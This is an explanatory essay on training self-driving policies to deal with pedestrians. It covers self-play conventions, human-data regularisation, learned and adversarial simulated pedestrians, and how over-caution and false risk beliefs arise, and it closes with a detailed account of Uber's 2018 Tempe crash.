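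When a policy drives only with copies of itself, it often hardly matters which rule they agree on. Suppose the copies let the car on the left go first when two cars meet, while people let the car on the right go first. Either rule works if everyone follows it. But when a copy on the left meets a person on the right, both go and they collide. If they swap sides, both wait. Self-play doesn't favor the human rule, because both rules earn the copies the same reward.

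Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured this problem with a benchmark called BehaviorBench. They trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward for reaching a goal without colliding or leaving the road, then tested it on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. When the other cars were copies of the policy, its rate of at-fault collisions was close to zero throughout the test series. When they followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, the rate was about ten times higher and didn't fall steadily even as training reached 100 billion steps. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, made the gap larger.

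The benchmark also gives each drive a score, which is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The average scores of the simple-reward policy, out of 100, depended heavily on who else was driving:

| Other traffic | Difficult scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 44.3 | 56.8 |
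| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 | 53.1 |

Overfitting doesn't explain all of this decline, because cautious drivers can block the road and replayed drivers can't brake for anyone. But a policy trained to imitate human drivers showed the opposite pattern in the difficult scenes, where it scored 33.3 among the self-play copies and 37.7 among replayed people, so replayed traffic is not harder for every kind of policy.

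The evidence covers only vehicles, because the pedestrians and cyclists in the benchmark just replay recordings. It is also uncertain how far the evidence applies to Gigaflow, which trained for about ten times as many steps and with randomised rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's randomisation highly effective but resource-intensive. The Tartu team also randomised its rewards, but still concluded that its policy relied too much on other vehicles cooperating.

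Distelzweig and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a rule-based planner drives, and the learned policy takes over only when the planner can't find an acceptable path. This raised the score among replayed drivers from 38.8 to 41.7. Other groups have tried to change what the policy learns, either by adding human driving to the training or by making the simulated road users more varied.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

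*SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges in putting self-play policies on real roads. It addresses this by rewarding the policy for behaving as a large model trained on human driving would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data would be enough. They call their method spiced self-play.

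They first trained a small network to copy human drivers from nine-second recordings in Waymo's public dataset, using only the car that made each recording, with a person driving it. They then froze this network and trained the driving policy by self-play. The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training minimised

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[D(τ ‖ π)]

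where θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings and L_PPO is the usual quantity that the reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, tries to make small. The second term is the penalty for departing from human driving. It compares the copied policy τ with the new policy π in the situations that the new policy gets into, and E is the average over those situations. The weight λ was 0.075. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

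D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a)/π(a))

with the sum running over all possible actions a.

For example, suppose the copied policy brakes 90% of the time in some situation and drives on 10% of the time. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. If it brakes only half the time, the divergence is 0.37, and if it brakes 1% of the time, 3.8. The penalty is therefore large when the policy stops doing something that people usually do, and smaller when it adds something new. A policy that drives like the copy half the time and otherwise does something the copy never does has a divergence of 0.69.

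#### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users replayed their recorded movements:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without any collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
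| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data, the rate of at-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds. A policy trained only by imitation, on 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The frozen copy drove poorly, and with 30 minutes of data it succeeded in only 37% of these scenes. It seems to have been useful as a guide to human habits rather than as a model of good driving.

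The last column shows a much smaller benefit. With 30 minutes of human data, the share of successful drives rose by only 0.1 percentage points, because other failures became more common. Cars left the road more than twice as often, which could endanger pedestrians if there is a pavement beyond the edge. The reward function deducted 1 point for either leaving the road or colliding, so it gave the policy no reason to prefer one to the other. Collisions that weren't the car's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. The spiced policy drives more slowly, and replayed cars, which can't brake, sometimes hit it from behind.

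Policies trained without human data sped through narrow gaps and finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average. Those trained with it took 6.4 seconds, kept larger distances and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that discounting later rewards favours arriving as early as possible, whereas people are usually content to arrive on time.

Collisions also became less violent. The share with a change in speed of more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Change in speed measures the risk to people inside vehicles, but it can make a collision with a pedestrian look harmless. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 10 m/s and carries her along, the car slows by only about 0.5 m/s.

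#### Recordings can't step back

The main limit of this test, as with Ren and colleagues' reconstructed scenes, is that the replayed people don't react to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some policies directly against replayed traffic instead of copies of themselves. These policies had an even lower at-fault collision rate among replayed people, 0.2 to 0.3%, but did worse than the spiced policies when they met their own copies. A low rate in this test may therefore partly reflect practice with road users who don't react to them.

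There is even less evidence about pedestrians. As in Tartu, the policy receives no label identifying which nearby road users are people. Thirty minutes of driving amounts to 200 short recordings, and probably only some of them show a driver responding to someone on foot. The penalty is also averaged over all situations, so if one in a thousand involves a crosswalk, driving unlike a human there adds very little to the penalty. In the 200 most difficult scenes, all with dense interaction, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

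*TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the policy to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore freely. Staying close to human habits may be an advantage in encounters with pedestrians, provided the recordings contain enough careful driving to copy.

### Giving simulated pedestrians their own goals

In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) trained pedestrians and cyclists alongside cars without any human examples. They worked at Applied Intuition, which develops self-driving software, and at the University of California, Berkeley. Gigaflow's network had already controlled pedestrians during training, but Chang and colleagues point out that those pedestrians moved according to the same equations as vehicles. In SHRED, pedestrians can stop at once, turn on the spot and walk or jog at up to 3 m/s.

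Pedestrians also have their own rewards. A pedestrian earns 1 point for reaching a goal 10 to 30 m away, such as the other end of a crosswalk. She loses 0.5 to 2 points in a collision, and 0.5 to 2 points for every second she spends on the road away from a crosswalk. Crossing a 7 m road at 1.4 m/s takes five seconds, so a pedestrian who does this away from a crosswalk loses 2.5 to 10 points, more than she earns for reaching her goal. The training traffic therefore probably contains few people who cross a whole road away from a crosswalk, although the researchers intended to allow some jaywalking.

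For a car, the basic collision penalty is between 2 and 4 points, and it doubles to between 4 and 8 if the car hits a pedestrian. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. This reward function gives a person more weight than a vehicle, which few of the older ones in Knox and colleagues' audit did.

The pedestrian's penalty for the same collision is less realistic, because she loses fewer points by being hit than the car loses by hitting her. In the game of chicken at an unmarked crossing, she had far more to lose. SHRED's pedestrians may therefore be bolder than real ones. Training cars with bolder pedestrians could be useful, since Crosato's simulated cars became aggressive when they trained only with a pedestrian who gave way easily.

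#### How realistic the traffic is

Chang and colleagues tested their traffic on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. For each recorded scene, a system generates 32 continuations, and it scores well if what people really did was likely, judging by those continuations. Scores range from 0 to 1, but real behaviour doesn't reach 1. The recordings scored 0.80 in Distelzweig and colleagues' selections of scenes.

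On the 2023 version, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. A script controlled Gigaflow's pedestrians in this test, so the scores are a slightly imperfect comparison of what each system learned. On the 2024 version, SHRED scored 0.721, just ahead of *SPACeR* at 0.717, even though *SPACeR* relies on a model trained on human data. A system trained by imitation was still the most realistic, at 0.752.

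The researchers then removed the differences between types of road user to see which of them mattered:

| Version of SHRED | All | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate movement and rewards | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Same movement for everyone | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Same rewards for everyone | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Same movement and rewards | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

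Pedestrians became less realistic mainly when they had a car's rewards, while the way they moved made almost no difference. The largest drop in realism was for vehicles in the last version, which combined "same movement" (every road user moved like a pedestrian) with "same rewards" (every road user had a car's rewards). Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that realistic pedestrians and cyclists also improve the driving, but some of the drop may have come from letting cars turn on the spot.

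A high score doesn't guarantee safe driving either. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the policy trained by imitation was more realistic than the spiced one but caused more than twice as many collisions.

#### Whether it helps the car

A second comparison is more informative about how cars treat people. Chang and colleagues trained another policy with the same vehicle movement and rewards, but with pedestrians who followed scripts and no cyclists at all. They tested both on InterPlan, a set of difficult scenes that includes jaywalkers, construction sites and accidents:

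| Training traffic | 80 official scenes | All 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians, no cyclists | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| Learning pedestrians and cyclists | 67.50 | 70.14 |

The improvement is large on the official scenes, which concentrate on encounters with other road users, and much smaller on the full set. The result supports the idea that a car learns to deal with people better when the people in its training also respond to the car. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pedestrians from that of cyclists, and an overall score doesn't show how often the car hit or frightened anyone. The team also didn't test the doubled penalty on its own, but both policies presumably had it, in which case it can't explain the difference between them.

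Chang and colleagues haven't tested SHRED in real-world driving, and they warn that self-play may not produce conventions that the rewards don't capture, such as finer points of right of way. At a crosswalk, for example, a car in SHRED loses nothing by driving past a pedestrian who stays on the kerb, and the pedestrian can avoid a collision by waiting there until the road is clear. Cars and pedestrians that learn together could equally well settle on cars stopping for people or people waiting for cars. A crosswalk test like the one in Tartu could show which rule they learned, but the paper doesn't report one.

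## Training against pedestrians who try to be hit

SHRED's pedestrians lose points when a car hits them, but other researchers have built pedestrians that gain points for being hit. Developers use these adversarial pedestrians, which are trained or scripted to cause a collision, because recordings of real traffic contain few dangerous encounters.

### Too few near misses

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main public recordings of traffic. Some cover only highways and contain no pedestrians. Large city datasets, such as Waymo's and nuScenes, include pedestrians, but mostly in routine traffic. Even drone recordings of busy junctions contain few near misses. Collisions are even harder to find, according to *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Priisalu,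 Pirinen and colleagues, 2022).

If one person in 10,000 steps off the kerb too late for the car to stop, a policy has to pass a million people to encounter this 100 times. An adversarial pedestrian can produce as many cases in 100 short simulations.

### The suicidal pedestrian

The best-known example is *Suicidal Pedestrian*, published in 2023, which uses reinforcement learning to train a pedestrian to run into a car in the CARLA simulator. It grew out of a master's thesis by Yuhang Yang at Aalto University in Finland. *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, describes two reward functions, one for any collision and one for a collision at high speed. A pedestrian can earn the first reward by walking into a car that has already stopped, which reveals no mistake by the car. The high-speed reward presumably favours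 collisions with a car that is still moving.

The car and the pedestrian can start almost anywhere on the map, and the pedestrian moves freely, so nobody has to script the encounter. *ChatScene* (2024) instead builds encounters from written descriptions, such as one in which a pedestrian waits behind a bus stop, sprints into the road and stops in front of the car. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (2023) adds the momentum of the impact to the pedestrian's reward, and the pedestrian learned to adjust its path to make collisions more lethal.

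Yang tested the suicidal pedestrian on two driving systems that had learned by imitation to drive directly from sensor data. The tests exposed wrong decisions by the cars. Only the pedestrian learned during the experiment, so the attacks couldn't distort what the driving systems had learned about people.

The collision rate in a test like this depends partly on how good the pedestrian is at getting hit, so a high rate doesn't mean that the car is dangerous on a real street. Some of the collisions are also unavoidable, as when someone steps out 10 m ahead of the car in the kerb example. A useful test has to separate these from the collisions that better driving would have prevented.

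A little evidence comes from outside the simulator. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two of its generated scenarios on a closed road with a real self-driving test vehicle. When a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, the vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs, even though the researchers had made the scenarios easier, for example by limiting its speed. This shows that at least one real vehicle had trouble with this kind of scene. However, 15 runs with one vehicle are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%, so the paper goes too far in calling the road tests definitive evidence that its scenarios reveal physical risks.

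### When the pedestrian gains whatever the car loses

A developer can also train the car against a hostile pedestrian, so that both improve. If they play a zero-sum game, training looks for the driving policy that achieves

max_π min_σ E[G(π, σ)]

where π is the driving policy, σ is the pedestrian's policy, G is the car's return and E is the average over everything that might happen. The pedestrian makes this average as low as possible, and the car picks the policy for which that lowest value is highest. The suicidal pedestrian is a slightly different opponent because it earns points only for collisions. A true zero-sum opponent also gains from delaying the car, so it might just stand in the road.

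A car that scores at least V on average against the worst possible pedestrian will average at least V against any other. But V may be very low. In the earlier invented example, arriving scores 20, staying parked scores −5 and crashing scores −105. If the pedestrian can force a crash whenever the car sets out, the car's best strategy is to stay parked. It then scores −5 everywhere, including on streets where it could safely have earned 20.

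Mixing adversaries with ordinary pedestrians is less extreme, but it can still give the policy a false belief about how often people step out. Let α be the share of training encounters with an adversary who always steps out too late for the car to stop, and p the probability that an ordinary person does so. If the policy can't tell them apart, it learns that the risk is

α + (1 − α)p

In the kerb example, a collision loses 100 points and stopping loses 2, so stopping scores better only when the risk of a collision is above 2%. The real risk is 0.6%, so the car should drive on. If 10% of the people it trains with are adversaries, it learns a risk of about 10.5% and stops for everyone at the kerb. A share of just over 1.4% is enough to push the learned risk above 2%.

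Suppose the car can also swerve into the oncoming lane, with a 1% chance of a head-on collision that loses it 100 points as well:

| Action | Average penalty at the learned risk | Average penalty at the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 |

The policy swerves, which raises the real risk of a collision from 0.6% to 1%. Overestimating the threat from pedestrians can therefore make a car more dangerous as well as slower.

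Overestimating the risk can also keep the car from moving at all. If ten people are standing along a street and the car has learned a 10.5% risk for each, that implies a 67% chance that at least one will step out too late. In the example with the parked car, driving scored better only if the risk of a crash was below 20%, so a car that had to choose between driving at full speed and staying parked would stay parked. At the real risk of 0.6% per person, the total is about 6%, and the car would drive.

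Raising the collision penalty is a better way to make a car cautious than keeping the false belief as a safety margin, because it doesn't distort the policy's estimate of which danger is more likely. The false belief could compensate for a penalty that is too light, as it is in many published reward functions. For the choice between stopping and holding speed, learning a risk of 10.5% instead of 0.6% has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by about 18. But a larger penalty would also apply to the head-on collision, so the car would stop instead of swerving.

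The size of the problem depends on whether the policy can tell adversaries from other pedestrians. If adversaries in training always sprint towards the car from far away, the policy may learn to treat only sprinters as threats. If they stand quietly until the last moment, they look like everyone else at a kerb, and the policy may learn to treat anyone standing there as a threat. Some real people deliberately block or attack driverless cars, but a policy that treats everyone as a threat will misjudge most people.

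### Measuring the over-caution

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) at the University of Leeds and the self-driving company Five AI measured the effect of tuning a car on pedestrians with exaggerated behavior. The car used a hand-written controller from CARLA, and they adjusted only the distance at which it makes an emergency stop.

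The team used COMMOTIONS, a model of human crossing behaviour, to simulate 100 different people at a zebra crossing. For each person, an algorithm searched for the time to appear, between 6 and 18 seconds before the car arrived, that led to the shortest gap between person and car. The gap was the time between one of them passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The algorithm could choose only when the person appeared, and the person then behaved as the model predicted. Even so, eight of the 100 people had a gap of less than 1.5 seconds, which the team counted as unsafe.

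They tuned the braking distance separately on these eight risky encounters, on an equal number of random encounters with COMMOTIONS pedestrians, and on an equal number with an older adversarial jaywalker. The jaywalker could dash into the road, freeze halfway across or suddenly retreat. The tuning looked for the distance that lost the car the least time while keeping gaps of at least 1.5 seconds and avoiding sharp braking. All the resulting controllers then faced the original 100 people:

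| Tuned on | Smallest gap | Average gap | Runs with sharp braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like pedestrians | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like pedestrians | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned on the jaywalker lost five times as much time as the one tuned on risky but plausible people, and braked sharply more than twice as often. Despite this extra caution, its smallest gap was shorter. The car tuned on random pedestrians still had gaps below the limit.

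This is only modest support for the argument about false beliefs, because a quarter of a second is a short delay and the controller didn't learn beliefs about people the way a trained policy might. The test also favoured the controllers tuned on COMMOTIONS, because that model simulated all the people in it. If a real pedestrian froze in the middle of the road, the controller tuned on the jaywalker might do better.

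Benchmarks can also penalise over-caution directly. A benchmark that counted only injuries would give a perfect score to a car that never moved. *HABIT*, which puts 4,730 recorded human movements into CARLA, measures both how severely a car injures people and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

### Keeping adversaries plausible

The Leeds method keeps its adversary plausible by letting it control when a person appears but not how the person behaves. Pu and colleagues instead started from real behaviour, training simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 dangerous encounters from drone recordings so that both learned how people try to avoid a crash. The two groups then kept learning in the CARLA simulator, where the learned policies took over whenever a collision was less than five seconds away.

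The resulting dataset contains more than 198,000 encounters. Its pedestrians try to escape, and the danger comes from the situation. The researchers report that people couldn't distinguish the generated evasive manoeuvres from real ones. That is encouraging, but even if each encounter looks realistic, the dataset may not contain rare and common reactions in the right proportions.

A developer can also correct the proportions during training by weighting the encounters. In the kerb example, late steps make up 10.5% of training encounters but only 0.6% of real ones. Weighting each late step at 0.057 and every other encounter at 1.11 makes the proportions match the real ones, while the policy still trains on many late steps. The developer needs to know how often people really step out late, which is hard to estimate because recordings contain so few examples.

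### Pedestrians who also want to cross safely

An alternative is to give the pedestrian her own goals and train her together with the car. Both sides then lose in a collision, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert believed their 2021 paper, *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to do this with deep reinforcement learning.

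The simulator had one car and one pedestrian at an unmarked crosswalk. The pedestrian could walk or wait, while the car could brake, accelerate or hold its speed. Each lost 0.01 points per time step until it reached its goal and 10 points in a collision, the same penalty as 1,000 steps of delay. The car also lost points for speeding. For comparison, the team trained another car with a pedestrian who followed a fixed rule, setting off only if the car was at least three seconds away.

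Random errors in each side's observations made the task harder, but the cars still avoided all collisions under most of the conditions tested. The learning pedestrian crossed more intelligently than the scripted one. However, as in SHRED, the pedestrian's collision penalty was unrealistically small compared with the car's.

#### Twelve pedestrians with different temperaments

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a car together with 12 pedestrians reduced collisions by 30% compared with training the car alone. The simulated map was small, with two junctions.

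The pedestrians follow routes that the software computes in advance, and their policy decides only whether to go or wait. Each has a tendency to jaywalk, τ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When the policy chooses to go, the pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk with probability 0.25τ. Jaywalking is therefore random, and the pedestrians don't learn when to do it. The car can't observe τ, so it can't predict who is likely to jaywalk.

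The 30% figure compares a car trained alone, in traffic where pedestrians never wait, with a co-trained car among pedestrians who have learned to wait. Both the car and the people around it are different. Aryan and colleagues also tested the other two combinations, with 500 drives for each:

| Collision rate | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained alone | 20% | 16% |
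| Co-trained car | 16% | 14% |

Replacing only the pedestrians or only the car reduces collisions from 20% to 16%. Part of the 30% improvement therefore comes from pedestrians getting out of the way, and a company can't retrain the people on real streets. The pedestrians in the study also received a bonus for waiting when the car approached fast, so avoiding a crash wasn't their only incentive to cooperate.

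In a fair comparison, where every car meets the same pedestrians, the co-trained car has a fifth fewer collisions among people who never wait and an eighth fewer among people who do. With 500 drives per combination, chance alone could produce differences of four or five percentage points if the drives were independent. Using the same scenarios for every car may reduce this noise, but the evidence that co-training improved the car itself is still weak. At least the co-trained car didn't do worse with people who never wait, as it might have if it had come to rely on people giving way.

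Jaywalkers made up 13% of crossings but were involved in 62% of collisions. Within 3 m of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 m/s, close to its top speed of 8.3 m/s. Near people on crosswalks, it averaged 5.4 m/s. Aryan and colleagues conclude that the car didn't anticipate jaywalking. But when they turned jaywalking off, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. If jaywalking had caused 62% of the collisions, the rate should have dropped to roughly 6%. Perhaps the car hit some of the same people at crosswalks instead.

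Even the best combination collided in one of every seven drives, and no drive lasted longer than 50 seconds. The researchers describe the result as a relative improvement under deliberately difficult conditions, not a guarantee of safety, and say that a real car would need additional safety layers. They tested on only one synthetic map. Like Trumpp's experiment, this one ran entirely in simulation, so it can't show that co-training would prevent collisions on real roads.

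### Pedestrians with human eyes and legs

A simulated pedestrian with her own goals can still behave strangely if she knows the exact speed of every car and reacts instantly. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) therefore gave both the pedestrian and the driver human limits on perception and movement in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*.

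In their model, people judge distance by how far below the horizon something appears, with a small random error in the angle. For a car approaching almost head-on, the resulting error in distance is roughly

d²ν/h

where d is the distance, ν is the error in the angle (in radians) and h is the height of the observer's eyes. For a pedestrian with an eye height of 1.6 m and an assumed error of a tenth of a degree, this is about 1 m when the car is 30 m away and almost 4 m when it is 60 m away. The pedestrian may also be looking elsewhere, which makes her estimate worse.

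The team compared four versions of the model with recordings from a real zebra crossing without traffic lights. The version with limits on both vision and movement matched human behaviour best. Limits on movement made changes of speed smoother, while limits on vision made the pedestrian's and the driver's behaviour more cautious and more varied. With the small amount of data available, this version also did better than a model trained by imitation.

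Even with human limits, designers still have to choose a reward function. Suppose a simulated driver loses 30 points for failing to yield and 0.5 points per second of delay. If nothing else affects its reward, it loses fewer points by yielding whenever the delay is under 60 seconds, so it would let almost anyone cross. If failing to yield lost only 3 points, the threshold would drop to 6 seconds, and the driver might not wait for someone who walks slowly.

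*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to roads with several lanes and heavy traffic. The simulated pedestrian notices only some of the nearby vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds she chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and her body takes another 0.35 seconds on average to respond. A car travelling at 10 m/s therefore covers about 3.5 to 6.5 m before she reacts to a change in its behaviour. Her reward balances safety against waiting, effort and crossing time.

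The model reproduces ten habits of real pedestrians documented in earlier studies. For example, its simulated pedestrian accepts smaller gaps after a long wait, and sometimes starts to cross and then retreats. When two cars are the same number of seconds away, it is more willing to cross in front of the faster one, perhaps because that car is farther off. By the researchers' own count, CARLA's standard pedestrian shows three of the ten habits and the suicidal pedestrian shows none. Yang built the suicidal pedestrian to find failures, so it shouldn't be faulted for lacking these habits, but the lack is a good reason not to use it as a car's main source of experience with people.

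These results also come from simulators, and they show that a pedestrian model can resemble people in certain ways, not that a car trained with it will be safer. Realistic pedestrians run or step back when a car gets too close, which could even make the car aggressive, as the cautious pedestrian did with Crosato's cars. The training traffic also needs people who don't notice the car or can't get out of its way.

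## The Uber death in Tempe and the Cruise dragging in San Francisco

The two best-documented collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians involved one woman who didn't react to the approaching car and another who couldn't. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road and didn't get out of the way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

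Neither investigation describes a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash, mentions machine learning only in general terms. The public version of the Cruise investigation omits much of the technical detail. It is therefore unclear in both cases exactly which parts were learned and which were written by hand. Engineers had probably trained the parts that recognise objects in sensor data, since that is standard practice. But the rules for handling a change in an object's label, an emergency or a collision appear to have been written by hand, and they largely determined what the cars did.

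### Six seconds of changing labels

Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, with a test driver behind the wheel.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the label to forecast the object's movement. Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. The software then adjusted the forecast using the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using those positions and treated the object as new.

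The car's records show what this did to the forecasts for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
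| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

None of these forecasts put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. She was walking across the road from left to right. If the software had kept her earlier positions, even the constant-velocity model would have shown her heading for the car's lane.

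At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

The lost time mattered because the braking needed to avoid Herzberg rose quickly. Assuming the half-second delay from the kerb example, the car could have stopped short of her by braking at about 2 m/s² when the radar first detected her. It would have needed about 3 m/s² at 3.9 seconds before impact and about 5 m/s² at 2.5 seconds. By 1.2 seconds it would have needed more than 8 m/s², even with brakes that acted instantly, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

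#### People outside crosswalks

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it didn't account for jaywalking. This serious omission doesn't explain the crash by itself, because the software could still use speed and direction to predict that someone would cross, as long as it consistently labelled them a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and each time it switched from one wrong label to another, it discarded the movement data that showed where she was going.

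Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its training course for test drivers covered jaywalking, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the job. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber hadn't adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber then replayed the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version and reported that it recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's own simulation doesn't show how much each fix contributed, because the new version included other changes too.

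### Why the car waited before braking

When the software detected the emergency, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the test driver could take over.

Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms. Its software sometimes detected dangers that didn't exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars 25 times in a year and a half, although the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms.

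A pause can be reasonable if somebody else responds during it, but the car did not warn the test driver when the pause began. The first alert sounded one second later, when the car was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg.

Once the pause was over, the car would brake as hard as the software's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow down gradually. The car therefore braked least in the most dangerous situations, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. It was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit Herzberg.

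Removing the pause alone might not have saved her. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. The late recognition of the danger and the slow build-up therefore mattered more than the pause.

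Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, where braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have worked. But when Thatcham Research in the UK tested a real car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

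Uber has since removed the pause and lets the car brake hard even if it can't avoid the collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't show whether the same change would have worked at 45 mph in 2018.

### The test driver

The test driver had to watch the road, keep her hands near the steering wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

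Video from inside the car shows that the safety driver spent about a third of the time it was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her last glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted around 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

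The Uber safety driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no activity at that time. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The road had working street lights, and nothing blocked the view. Herzberg becomes visible in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but the video makes the road look much darker than it did to investigators who visited it at night.

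#### From two people to one

When this test driver began her training, each car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs because it thought the new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both. The change also allowed Uber to put more cars on the road.

The NTSB found that removing the second person from the car made the test driver's job harder, because the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also left no one else in the car to spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road.

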